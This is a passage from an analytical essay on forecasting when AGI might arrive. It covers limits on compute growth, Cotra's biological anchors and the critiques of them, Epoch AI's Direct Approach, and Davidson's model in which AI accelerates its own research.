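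These results make it hard to argue that language models only repeat what people have written, but they are weaker evidence about whether models can learn on the job. Software can check a formal proof or a translated program, so these tasks suit reinforcement learning unusually well, while a manager may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. The faster rise of the index also gives the critics some support, because it began with a new training method and not just more compute. Anyone who projects algorithmic progress forward assumes that researchers will keep finding such ideas.

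### When growth has to slow

Epoch AI says the trends in compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030". Genewein and colleagues also think growth could last at least until the end of the decade, though they say current methods might reach their limits by then. But Epoch AI's own figures suggest some growth rates will have to fall a little earlier.

The supply of chips is one reason training compute may not keep growing this fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. If the largest training runs grow 5 times a year, their share of the world's AI compute doubles annually. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of that compute in 2025, an average of about 8% each. A company that started at 8% and doubled its share every year would need all of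 the world's AI compute by about 2029. It could delay reaching that limit by using more of its own chips for a single training run or by training for longer. But it also needs chips to serve customers, and Epoch AI found that customer demand was growing much faster than supply.

Projecting spending gives a similar date. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and its spending has been quadrupling each year. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year, or 8% of today's American GDP. That is more than three times what the five largest data-centre builders together were expected to invest in 2026. AI revenue would have to grow enormously to pay for it.

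Power supply and construction adjust more slowly. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. A site with a hundred times the computing power would need 110 gigawatts and $3.5 trillion at the same ratios. Three years of falling chip prices might cut the cost to about $1 trillion, and newer chips would need less power for the same work, but the project would still be far larger than anything under construction.

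A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so plans for 2028 are already partly visible. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The computing power of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate it would reach 6 million H100s by January 2028. Unless another site overtakes Hyperion, growth in the largest data centres is about to slow.

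Data could also become scarce. Under the scaling law that most developers follow, model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the data. If the data stays fixed, so does the term *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>, and larger models bring diminishing gains. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around this fairly smoothly by having AI generate its own data through practice, in simulations and in the real world. That seems likely to work best where results can be checked, as in mathematics and programming.

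These limits wouldn't stop progress outright, but they will probably keep training compute from growing 5 times a year much beyond 2029. Its growth will probably depend more and more on chip supply, which has been growing about half as fast.

### How long a gap of six orders of magnitude takes

Suppose AGI needs a million times more effective compute than the best current models have, a gap of six orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, closing the gap takes 6/log<sub>10</sub> *g* years.

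| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stays flat, chips improve 1.5 times and algorithms 3 times | 4.5 times | 9.2 |
| Training compute grows 5 times, algorithms improve 1.6 times | 8 times | 6.6 |
| Genewein and colleagues' rounded estimate | 10 times | 6.0 |
| Training compute grows 5 times, algorithms improve 3 times | 15 times | 5.1 |
| Training compute grows 4 times, algorithms improve 6 times | 24 times | 4.3 |
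| Training compute grows 5 times, algorithms improve 20 times | 100 times | 3.0 |

The number of years needed to close the gap varies much less than the growth rate. The fastest rate in the table is 22 times the slowest, but it closes the gap only about three times as quickly. An error in the size of the gap can matter as much as an error in the growth rate. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, each extra order of magnitude in the gap adds a year. If it grows 4.5-fold, each adds about a year and a half.

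The table assumes that each rate holds until the gap closes. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year for three years and 4.5-fold a year after that, closing the gap would take 6.8 years instead of 5.1.

A slowdown in training compute would slow effective compute more if algorithmic gains depend on scale. Suppose training compute has been growing 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, and growth in training compute then drops to 2-fold. If efficiency is independent of compute, effective compute still grows 6-fold a year and the gap takes 7.7 years to close. If efficiency rises only because compute does, efficiency growth falls to 1.6-fold a year, effective compute grows 3.2-fold, and the gap takes almost 12 years to close.

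## Estimating the compute that AGI would need

The gap of six orders of magnitude was only an example, and to get a date, a forecaster has to estimate how much compute AGI would need. Nobody has built an AGI to measure, so many forecasters have used the human brain as a guide. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on the number of operations the brain performs each second, and that he changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach and each predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

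These early forecasts left out the compute needed for learning, which even a computer as fast as a brain would have to do. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to estimate it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Her milestone was a "transformative model", a single AI model that would count as transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. She asked how much compute it would take to train one with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much.

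### From the brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second. She drew on a report by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses (connections between nerve cells), each active 0.1 to 2 times a second. Artificial systems are probably less well designed than brains, so she assumed a model would need ten times as much compute, or 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words when reading.

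The next step is to estimate the number of parameters. Ordinary neural networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra thought that processing 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would match human speed. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, which gives the model 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters.

Larger models need more training data, and some kinds of data take much more compute than others. Cotra's formula is

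training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*<sup>*α*</sup>.

*F* is the FLOP per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *KP*<sup>*α*</sup> is the number of data points the model needs, with *K* and *α* estimated from theory and from existing models. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is a second or less for predicting the next word, and perhaps a few minutes at most for handling customer-service calls. A model that had to learn how to master a new profession might need years of experience for each data point.

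Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, with plausible values from one second to several years. A model has to learn many skills with different horizons, and the average depends on the mix. Suppose a fixed share of the training data goes to one-second skills, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. If the share is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

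She therefore split the neural network estimate into three, with short, medium and long horizons. The medium one has a typical horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, so each data point requires 10<sup>16</sup> × 32,000 = 3.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Her central estimate for the whole training run is 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, which implies about 10<sup>14</sup> data points, or one for every three parameters.

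Three more estimates are based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution. The table gives Cotra's central estimates for all six "anchors" and the weights listed in a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What one brain computes by the age of 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
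| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10<sup>31</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | A model that runs at the same speed but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10<sup>38</sup> | 20% |
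| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None suffices | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does in a billion seconds (32 years), which is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at a rate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

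The resulting 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP still seemed too low to her. AlphaStar had used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and cost around $1 million to train, and if a little more compute could produce a transformative model, some rich company would presumably have trained one already. She therefore ruled out values below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and gave less probability to those between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup>. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its central estimate to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

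Cotra estimated the compute used by evolution by assuming that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP a second. With 10<sup>21</sup> such animals alive at any time, their nervous systems would have performed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a second for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in all. She thought engineers could probably improve on natural selection but did not lower the figure, partly to keep the report simple.

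The genome anchor treats the 750 million bytes of human DNA as the parameters that evolution had to find. Cotra was sceptical because mice have about as much DNA as people. If the size of the genome determined the cost of training, a mouse-sized model that could learn a new video game in about an hour should have cost roughly $2 million to train in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn this quickly.

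### When a developer could afford it

Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that training a brain-sized model on the longest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021. Cotra expected cheaper compute, higher spending and better algorithms to make such training possible. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and at first double every 2.5 years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She chose the cap by comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which cost about 1.7% and 3.6% of one year's American GDP, spread over several years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

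These inputs and the weighted anchors gave a 10% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 for her own forecast. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the early years, when regulation and other obstacles might cause delays, and too low for later years, because researchers would have decades to find cheaper methods.

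Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that in August 2022 she moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040. She had underestimated how much compute a dollar buys. A newer chip gave two to three times as much compute per dollar, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers were using about half of a chip's theoretical capacity instead of a third. With these corrections, a dollar in 2025 would buy 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, almost ten times her first figure. But at the growth rates in her report, a tenfold increase takes less than three years, so most of the shift in her median must have come from other changes in her views.

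### One anchor worked through to a date

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight, and a simple calculation gives its date as 2045. The calculation assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2.5 years, so that all three trends have the same pace. By 2045, spending has doubled eight times, from $1 billion to $256 billion, which is still below the cap. The FLOP a dollar buys has also doubled eight times, to 10<sup>20</sup>, so a developer can afford about 2.6 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. Algorithms have had 25 years to improve since 2020, so the compute needed has halved ten times, from 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> to 2.9 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, which is roughly what the developer can afford.

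The second column below repeats the calculation with growth rates that researchers have measured since. Training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025.

| | Cotra's inputs | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Compute needed with the algorithms of 2025 | 7.5 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP | 1.2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP |
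| Remaining gap | 19 million times | 250,000 times |
| Growth in effective compute | 2.3 times a year | 15 times a year |
| Time to close the gap | 20 years | 4.6 years |
| Date | 2045 | Early 2030 |

Only part of the difference comes from what had already happened by 2025. At Cotra's growth rate, even the smaller gap would take 15 years to close. The 2030 date therefore depends on very fast growth continuing until then. The largest training run would have to use about 1,600 times as much compute as Grok 4, and if costs kept growing by a factor of 3.5 each year, it would cost about 300 times as much.

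If training compute grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year from 2025, in line with recent growth in chip sales, the date moves to late 2031. If algorithms also improve by a factor of only 1.6 a year from 2020 onwards, it moves to late 2036. Even with these large changes in the inputs, all the dates fall well before 2045.

With measured growth, developers also reach the other anchors sooner than with Cotra's inputs. They reach the short-horizon estimate in early 2027 instead of 2035, and the long-horizon estimate in early 2033 instead of the late 2050s. Grok 4's training already used the equivalent of about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2020 terms, 12 times the central estimate for the lifetime anchor. No transformative model appeared in 2025, so the lifetime estimate was probably too low, as Cotra suspected.

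### How her inputs compare with events

Cotra's forecast for the largest training run of 2025 was close, though partly by luck. She expected 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute was much cheaper than she had assumed in 2020. At the price in her 2022 revision, a run of that size would have cost about $130 million rather than $1 billion.

Her growth rates were much less accurate. The table compares them with later measurements and with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on global risks. Some of the tournament's questions match Cotra's inputs fairly closely.

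| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Median superforecaster, 2022 | Measured since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Already above $35 million by 2023 |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 7 months |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> in 2025 | 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> in 2024 | About 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> by 2023 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | About 1.7 years |
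| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 8 months |

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast of effective compute to algorithms. By its figures, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year rather than the expected 3.6, and algorithms improved by a factor of 3 a year rather than 1.3. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can't optimise directly for something that nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecasting model.

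That explanation fits the years up to 2025 better than the years after. Cotra expected spending to rise very quickly until 2025 and then slow to a doubling every 2.5 years, or growth of 1.3 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year, so her forecast of spending growth after 2025 is currently at least as far off as her forecast of algorithmic progress. Spending may still slow, but she expected the slowdown to start earlier and from a lower level of effective compute.

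The superforecasters were even more cautious about spending. Many started from the cost of existing projects and added a modest multiplier, while Cotra asked what a company might pay for something as valuable as a transformative model. One team acknowledged in its summary that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data on chip prices. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices worse than those already available.

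With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gives a 3% chance of affordable compute by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. The model's median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090, and spending growth accounts for more of the change than any other input. With their most aggressive inputs, the median is about 2065. The forecasters answered separate questions about technology and never endorsed the model. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, compared with 35% from the model with their inputs. The direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year, and they gave AGI itself a 13% chance.

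Faster growth rates also explain why reruns of Tom Davidson's model give a date of about 2030. The model uses Cotra's approach to compute and adds AI's contribution to its own development. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* raises the model's growth in effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times, and adds newer estimates of how much research AI can already automate. The average date for full automation of the economy moves from about 2040 in the original model to 2030, and separate scenarios give 2026, 2027 to 2028, and 2035. Astral Codex Ten reports a 2025 rerun by John Crox that also gives 2030, but this seems to be the same work, so it shouldn't count as a second result. The calculation by hand also gives 2030 without including AI's contribution to its own development, but it isn't independent evidence because it uses much the same growth data.

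### Objections to the anchors

Nobody knows how much computation the brain does to within a factor of ten, or even a hundred. Counting synapses and how often they fire is only a start, because it doesn't show how many operations a computer would need to reproduce what each synapse does. For the neural network anchors, Cotra estimated that a tenfold increase in the figure for the brain's computation raises training compute about a hundredfold, because a model that does ten times as much computation per second also has about ten times as many parameters and so needs more data.

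If the brain does 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second instead of 10<sup>15</sup>, the compute needed for training rises by a factor of about 10,000. That adds 11 years at Cotra's growth rates, or about three and a half years if growth is 15-fold a year. Cotra defends her estimate by saying that she used a wide probability distribution for the brain, not a single figure. The distribution deals with the uncertainty honestly, but the median still depends on where she centred it.

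Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued mainly that evolution, a growing child and a training run use computation so differently that the amount one needed reveals very little about the others. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he expected AI earlier than Cotra did, and had once offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

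One of his examples, which *Bio Anchors* reproduces, shows the problem with assuming that better methods steadily reduce the compute needed. If algorithms halve the requirement every few years, someone in 2006 should have been able to play Go as well as AlphaGo did in 2016 by using 8 to 16 times as much compute. But in 2006 researchers were only just learning how to train deep neural networks, and the extra compute seems unlikely to have made up for what they had yet to discover.

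Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the essay attacks assumptions Cotra didn't make. She was asking when brute-force approaches, such as imitating evolution or training one gigantic model on year-long tasks, would become affordable. She wasn't predicting that a developer would use them, and a better method could produce transformative AI sooner. I think this defends her reasoning well but her median only partly, because if better methods are likely to arrive first, the date for brute force is later than the date people want to know.

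Astral Codex Ten's retrospective finds that scaling has continued to work since 2020 and that no breakthrough has made effective compute useless as a measure, which supports Cotra's approach. Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date also looks better than her median of 2052, though so far the reason has been faster growth under existing methods.

Another objection is that the result depends on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgement. With her growth rates, putting all the weight on the short horizon gives 2035 and putting it all on the long horizon gives the late 2050s, while other mixes can give almost any date in between. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, changed the weights and several other inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and concluded that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period. He also argued that Cotra's use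 of fixed values for trends such as algorithmic progress made the model too confident.

The blogger Nostalgebraist similarly complained that the elaborate model mostly restates an assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper. Astral Codex Ten replies that a forecast can rest on an assumption and still be informative, and that the weights mattered less than people feared because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the median, but this middle anchor could still be wrong. A forecaster who thinks short horizons are enough still gets a much earlier date.

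The choice between a short and a long horizon matters less when effective compute grows faster. Each extra order of magnitude of required compute adds almost three years at Cotra's growth rates, but only about ten months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. As long as growth doesn't slow, the short- and long-horizon dates are more than 20 years apart at Cotra's rates and six years apart at the faster rate.

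Astral Codex Ten also argues that a horizon of seconds can't be enough for AGI, because AI can now do tasks that take people hours. I don't think this follows, because Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each training signal, while the task lengths measure what a finished model can do. A model might learn mostly from short examples and still manage long tasks, as people who favour the short horizon expect.

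### Bounds instead of a date

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method without claiming that it can find the most likely year. He agrees that transformative AI almost certainly won't come from the kind of training run Cotra described. He expects many systems to take over more and more work, helped by new investment and better designs. Cotra's model also leaves out obstacles that have little to do with compute, such as finding enough training data for difficult tasks. He contrasts her model with climate models, which try to include every major influence on the temperature.

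Karnofsky used the method to identify which probabilities are hard to defend. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford almost any training run that anyone thinks necessary by 2060, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He put the chance of transformative AI by then at 50% and could sympathise with estimates from 25% to 75%. He put the chance at two in three by 2100 and at least 10% by 2036, and had little sympathy for 2036 estimates below 10% or above 50%.

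His lower limits have held up better than his upper limit for 2036. He justified the upper limit partly by saying that long-horizon training would still be far too expensive and that 15 years might be too short to solve the remaining problems. The first reason depends on how quickly the compute developers can afford grows, so it is much weaker if effective compute really is growing 10 to 15 times a year. The second still applies, because even an enormous amount of compute doesn't provide good training data or a way to judge a year's work.

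### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a way to estimate the compute AGI would need without comparing AI to a brain. It uses the scaling laws for a language model's loss to estimate how long a text would have to be before a judge could tell whether a person or the model had written it.

If a model could write whole research papers that an expert judge couldn't distinguish from scientists' papers, it could presumably do much of the thinking that goes into them. The length of the text matters because a single sentence may give the judge almost no evidence, but small mistakes add up over a long argument and the judge has many chances to notice them.

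The mathematics is fairly simple for an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely people and the model are to write each token. Let *d* be the model's loss minus *E*, the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor. When the judge reads human text, each token provides *d* units of evidence on average that a person wrote it. A judge who starts at even odds and wants odds of 100 to 1 needs ln 100, or about 4.6 units, and therefore has to read

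*n* = 4.6/*d* tokens.

With *d* = 0.01, the judge needs 460 tokens, or about a page. For the judge to need 4,600 tokens, about the length of a short paper, *d* has to fall to 0.001. If *d* is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154, as in one of the scaling laws described earlier, that reduction takes about 3 million times as much compute.

If the argument works, the compute needed for perfect imitation is an upper bound on what AGI would need, and the true requirement is probably lower. A model that copies scientists well enough to fool the judge must also reproduce their writing habits and typing errors, which don't help it do science. Developers can also use reinforcement learning or give the model tools, and either may take much less compute than imitating people ever more closely.

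To get a median date from an upper bound on compute, the forecaster has to choose a distribution for how far below the bound the true requirement might be, then combine it with growth in spending, hardware and algorithms. Epoch AI's default inputs produce the median of 2036 in this way. Those inputs extrapolate past trends and don't represent the overall view of Epoch AI's staff, according to *xpt forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*.

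The Direct Approach's date is sensitive to the same inputs as Cotra's. It gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the tournament superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the tournament experts' inputs. Growth in spending accounts for the largest part of the difference from the default forecast, closely followed by algorithmic progress. For both of these inputs, the tournament's 90% ranges don't overlap with Epoch AI's 80% ranges. Estimating compute from scaling laws instead of the brain therefore doesn't remove the disagreement about how fast spending will grow and algorithms will improve.

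The compute estimate has its own weaknesses. Human judges need more text than the ideal judge, and the forecaster has to guess how much more. If they need ten times as much, they already need 4,600 tokens to detect the example model at *d* = 0.01, so the extra factor of 3 million in compute is unnecessary. The exponent matters even more. With the value of −0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found, reducing *d* tenfold takes about 60 billion times as much compute instead of 3 million.

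The calculation also extends scaling laws far beyond any observed training run. As the loss approaches *E*, a small error in *E* causes a proportionally large error in *d*. If the model's loss is 0.01 above the estimated *E* but the true *E* is 0.005 lower than the estimate, *d* is 0.015 and the judge needs a third less text. Data may also run out, since using 3 million times the compute would require about 1,800 times the data.

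A model could also write a convincing paper without doing the research, by inventing plausible measurements, and a judge who sees only the text might be unable to tell. This hardly matters in mathematics, because the paper contains the proof. But much of the work in biology or engineering happens in a laboratory, and a model that imitates written results perfectly might still be unable to produce real ones. The supposed upper bound could therefore be too low in those fields.

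## Models in which AI speeds up its own research

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that effective compute grows at a fixed rate, but that rate should rise when AI does part of the research behind the growth. For example, if algorithms are improving threefold a year and AI then takes over enough of the work for the same staff to do twice as much research, they can make two years of progress in one. Algorithms should then at first improve about ninefold a year.

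A model can simulate AI speeding up its own research in short time steps. Each step starts from the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the share of research tasks that AI can do. AI and human researchers together then improve algorithms and chips, which raises effective compute for the next step.

### When people do what is left

Imagine a research project of 100 equal tasks that takes people 100 days. If AI does 50 of the tasks instantly, people need only 50 days for the rest, and if AI does 90, they need 10 days. In general, if AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research runs

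1/(1 − *f*)

times as fast. That is 2 times for 50%, 10 times for 90% and 100 times for 99%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, just as going from nothing to 50% does.

The effect on the date of AGI is smaller than these numbers suggest, because the largest speedups come when AGI is already close. Suppose the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them would take eight years to cross at a steady pace. Suppose also that the share of tasks AI can do, *f*, rises evenly across the gap, and that everything behind effective compute speeds up with research. Each part of the gap then takes 1 − *f* times as long as it would at the steady pace. This factor falls from 80% to zero, with an average of 40%, so the crossing takes 3.2 years instead of eight.

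Running more copies of an AI doesn't help with tasks it can't do at all. Tadepalli therefore models two separate effects of better technology: each chip does more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the first effect alone can increase research only up to a limit.

### Davidson's thresholds and production function

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added this loop to Cotra's method. His milestone is AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, including the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough chips for AI to do all this work, though people may still be doing it. He weights each task by what people earned from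 doing it in 2020.

Davidson's central estimate is that training AI to do all these tasks would take 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is ten times his figure for transformative AI, Cotra's milestone, because he thought AGI would be harder to build. He estimated 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP for AI that could do 20% of the tasks, a gap of four orders of magnitude.

Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap is weak, and he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparing people's brain sizes and IQ scores suggests only one or two. If the last tasks require training on month-long projects, the gap could exceed five orders of magnitude. It could also be very small,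 because companies often find it hard to automate only part of a job, so AI might not be much use until it can do nearly all of it.

The model has three production functions, for chip research, software research and the rest of the economy, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. They allow some substitution between tasks, so plenty of AI work on one task can partly make up for too little human work on another. In a simplified version, with *x* for the amount of work on each task,

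output = (average of *x*<sup>*ρ*</sup> over all tasks)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>.

The more negative *ρ* is, the harder it is to substitute one task for another. If people divide their work evenly among the remaining tasks and AI does unlimited work on its own tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*)<sup>1 − 1/*ρ*</sup>. With no substitution, the exponent is 1, which gives the simple bottleneck formula, and automating half the tasks doubles output. Davidson's best guess of *ρ* = −0.5 makes the exponent 3, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by up to 8. If AI only matches human output on each task, output only doubles.

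The full model also includes physical equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would raise economic output about sixfold and speed up chip research about 100-fold.

### Investment, chips and algorithms

In Davidson's model, investment starts to rise rapidly when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, a point he calls "wake up". The table gives his central inputs.

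| Input | Central value |
|---|---|
| World spending on AI computing after wake-up | Doubles every 3 years |
| Share of the world's AI computing in the largest training run | Triples each year until it reaches a cap |
| Labour and equipment in chip research | Grow 17% a year after wake-up, 4% before |
| Return to chip research | Each doubling of all past research doubles FLOP per dollar 5 times |
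| Labour in software research | Grows 25% a year after wake-up, 20% before |
| Return to software research | Each doubling of all past research doubles efficiency 1.25 times |

As AI takes on more tasks, it contributes to research on chips and software and makes the economy larger, which leaves more money for training. In the full model, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 12 years with human effort alone and about 5 with AI's help. This speed-up of roughly 2.5 times is the same as in the simple calculation above.

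Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges, first using his preferred distribution for the compute AGI needs and then a much lower one.

| Median compute needed, with 2020 algorithms | 10% chance of full automation by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by | Median time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP | 2029 | 2043 | 2070 | 2.9 years |
| 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP | 2027 | 2033 | 2044 | 1.7 years |

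*Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from the model, gives a median of 2038 for 20% automation. That is five years before the median for full automation, although the median time between the two is only 2.9 years. Simulations with late dates tend to have long gaps, and the 2.9 years leaves out those in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100. (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years, presumably from a different run.)

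The 2043 median is ten years earlier than the one Davidson gets when he uses Cotra's method with the same distribution for the compute needed. In his central scenario, about six years of the difference come from AI's help with research and economic growth, and about two come from faster growth in the share of world output spent on training.

His growth rates are now out of date, like Cotra's. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year from the Grok 4 training run of July 2025, it reaches 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP in 2020 terms in early 2028 and 10<sup>36</sup> in mid-2031, without help from AI. If AI made growth through those last four orders of magnitude 2.5 times faster, full automation would move forward to 2029. But this assumes that AI also speeds up spending and chip production, and a factory takes years to build however good its design is.

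### Which inputs matter for the date

In Davidson's model, the forecast date depends most on how much compute AGI needs. Lowering the median estimate of that compute by five orders of magnitude moved the median date ten years earlier. The rate of algorithmic progress matters next most. Davidson cautiously assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, and a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer. Letting AI think for longer to make up for a smaller training run would also bring the date forward, by about five years in the central scenario.

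If the compute needed for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap between the compute needed for 20% automation and for 100% automation makes AGI arrive earlier. If AGI requires 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP and the gap is six orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of the work at 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and has a long time to speed up research. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, AI can't do 20% of the work until 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP. Going from 20% to 100% automation then takes less time, but AGI arrives later because AI has helped less with the research along the way.

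Other inputs hardly affect when AGI arrives but strongly affect what happens afterwards. One is the compute needed to run an AGI. On Davidson's central inputs, the world could run about 10 trillion copies by the time somebody trained the first one, so a tenfold error in this input would barely change the date, though it would change how much research the copies could do. Another is how much equipment and experiments limit fully automated research. Davidson expected software efficiency to double within a month of AGI and AI to far surpass human ability in less than a year.

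All these dates assume that companies use AI as soon as it is good enough and that displaced researchers move straight to other tasks. Davidson thought such delays would make the move from 20% to 100% take about 30% longer. His model also leaves out training data and relies on what he calls "hacky assumptions" about investment. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to test such models as rigorously as climate or economic models, which seems sensible when so many of the inputs are one person's guesses.

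### Diminishing returns

Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down, because researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. Economists often write the rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency *A* as

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*<sup>*φ*</sup>*L*<sup>*λ*</sup>,

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* shows how past progress affects new discoveries, and *λ* is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress.

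Once AI does all the research, better algorithms let developers run more AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*<sup>*φ* + *λ* − 1</sup>, so growth speeds up without more chips only if *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1.

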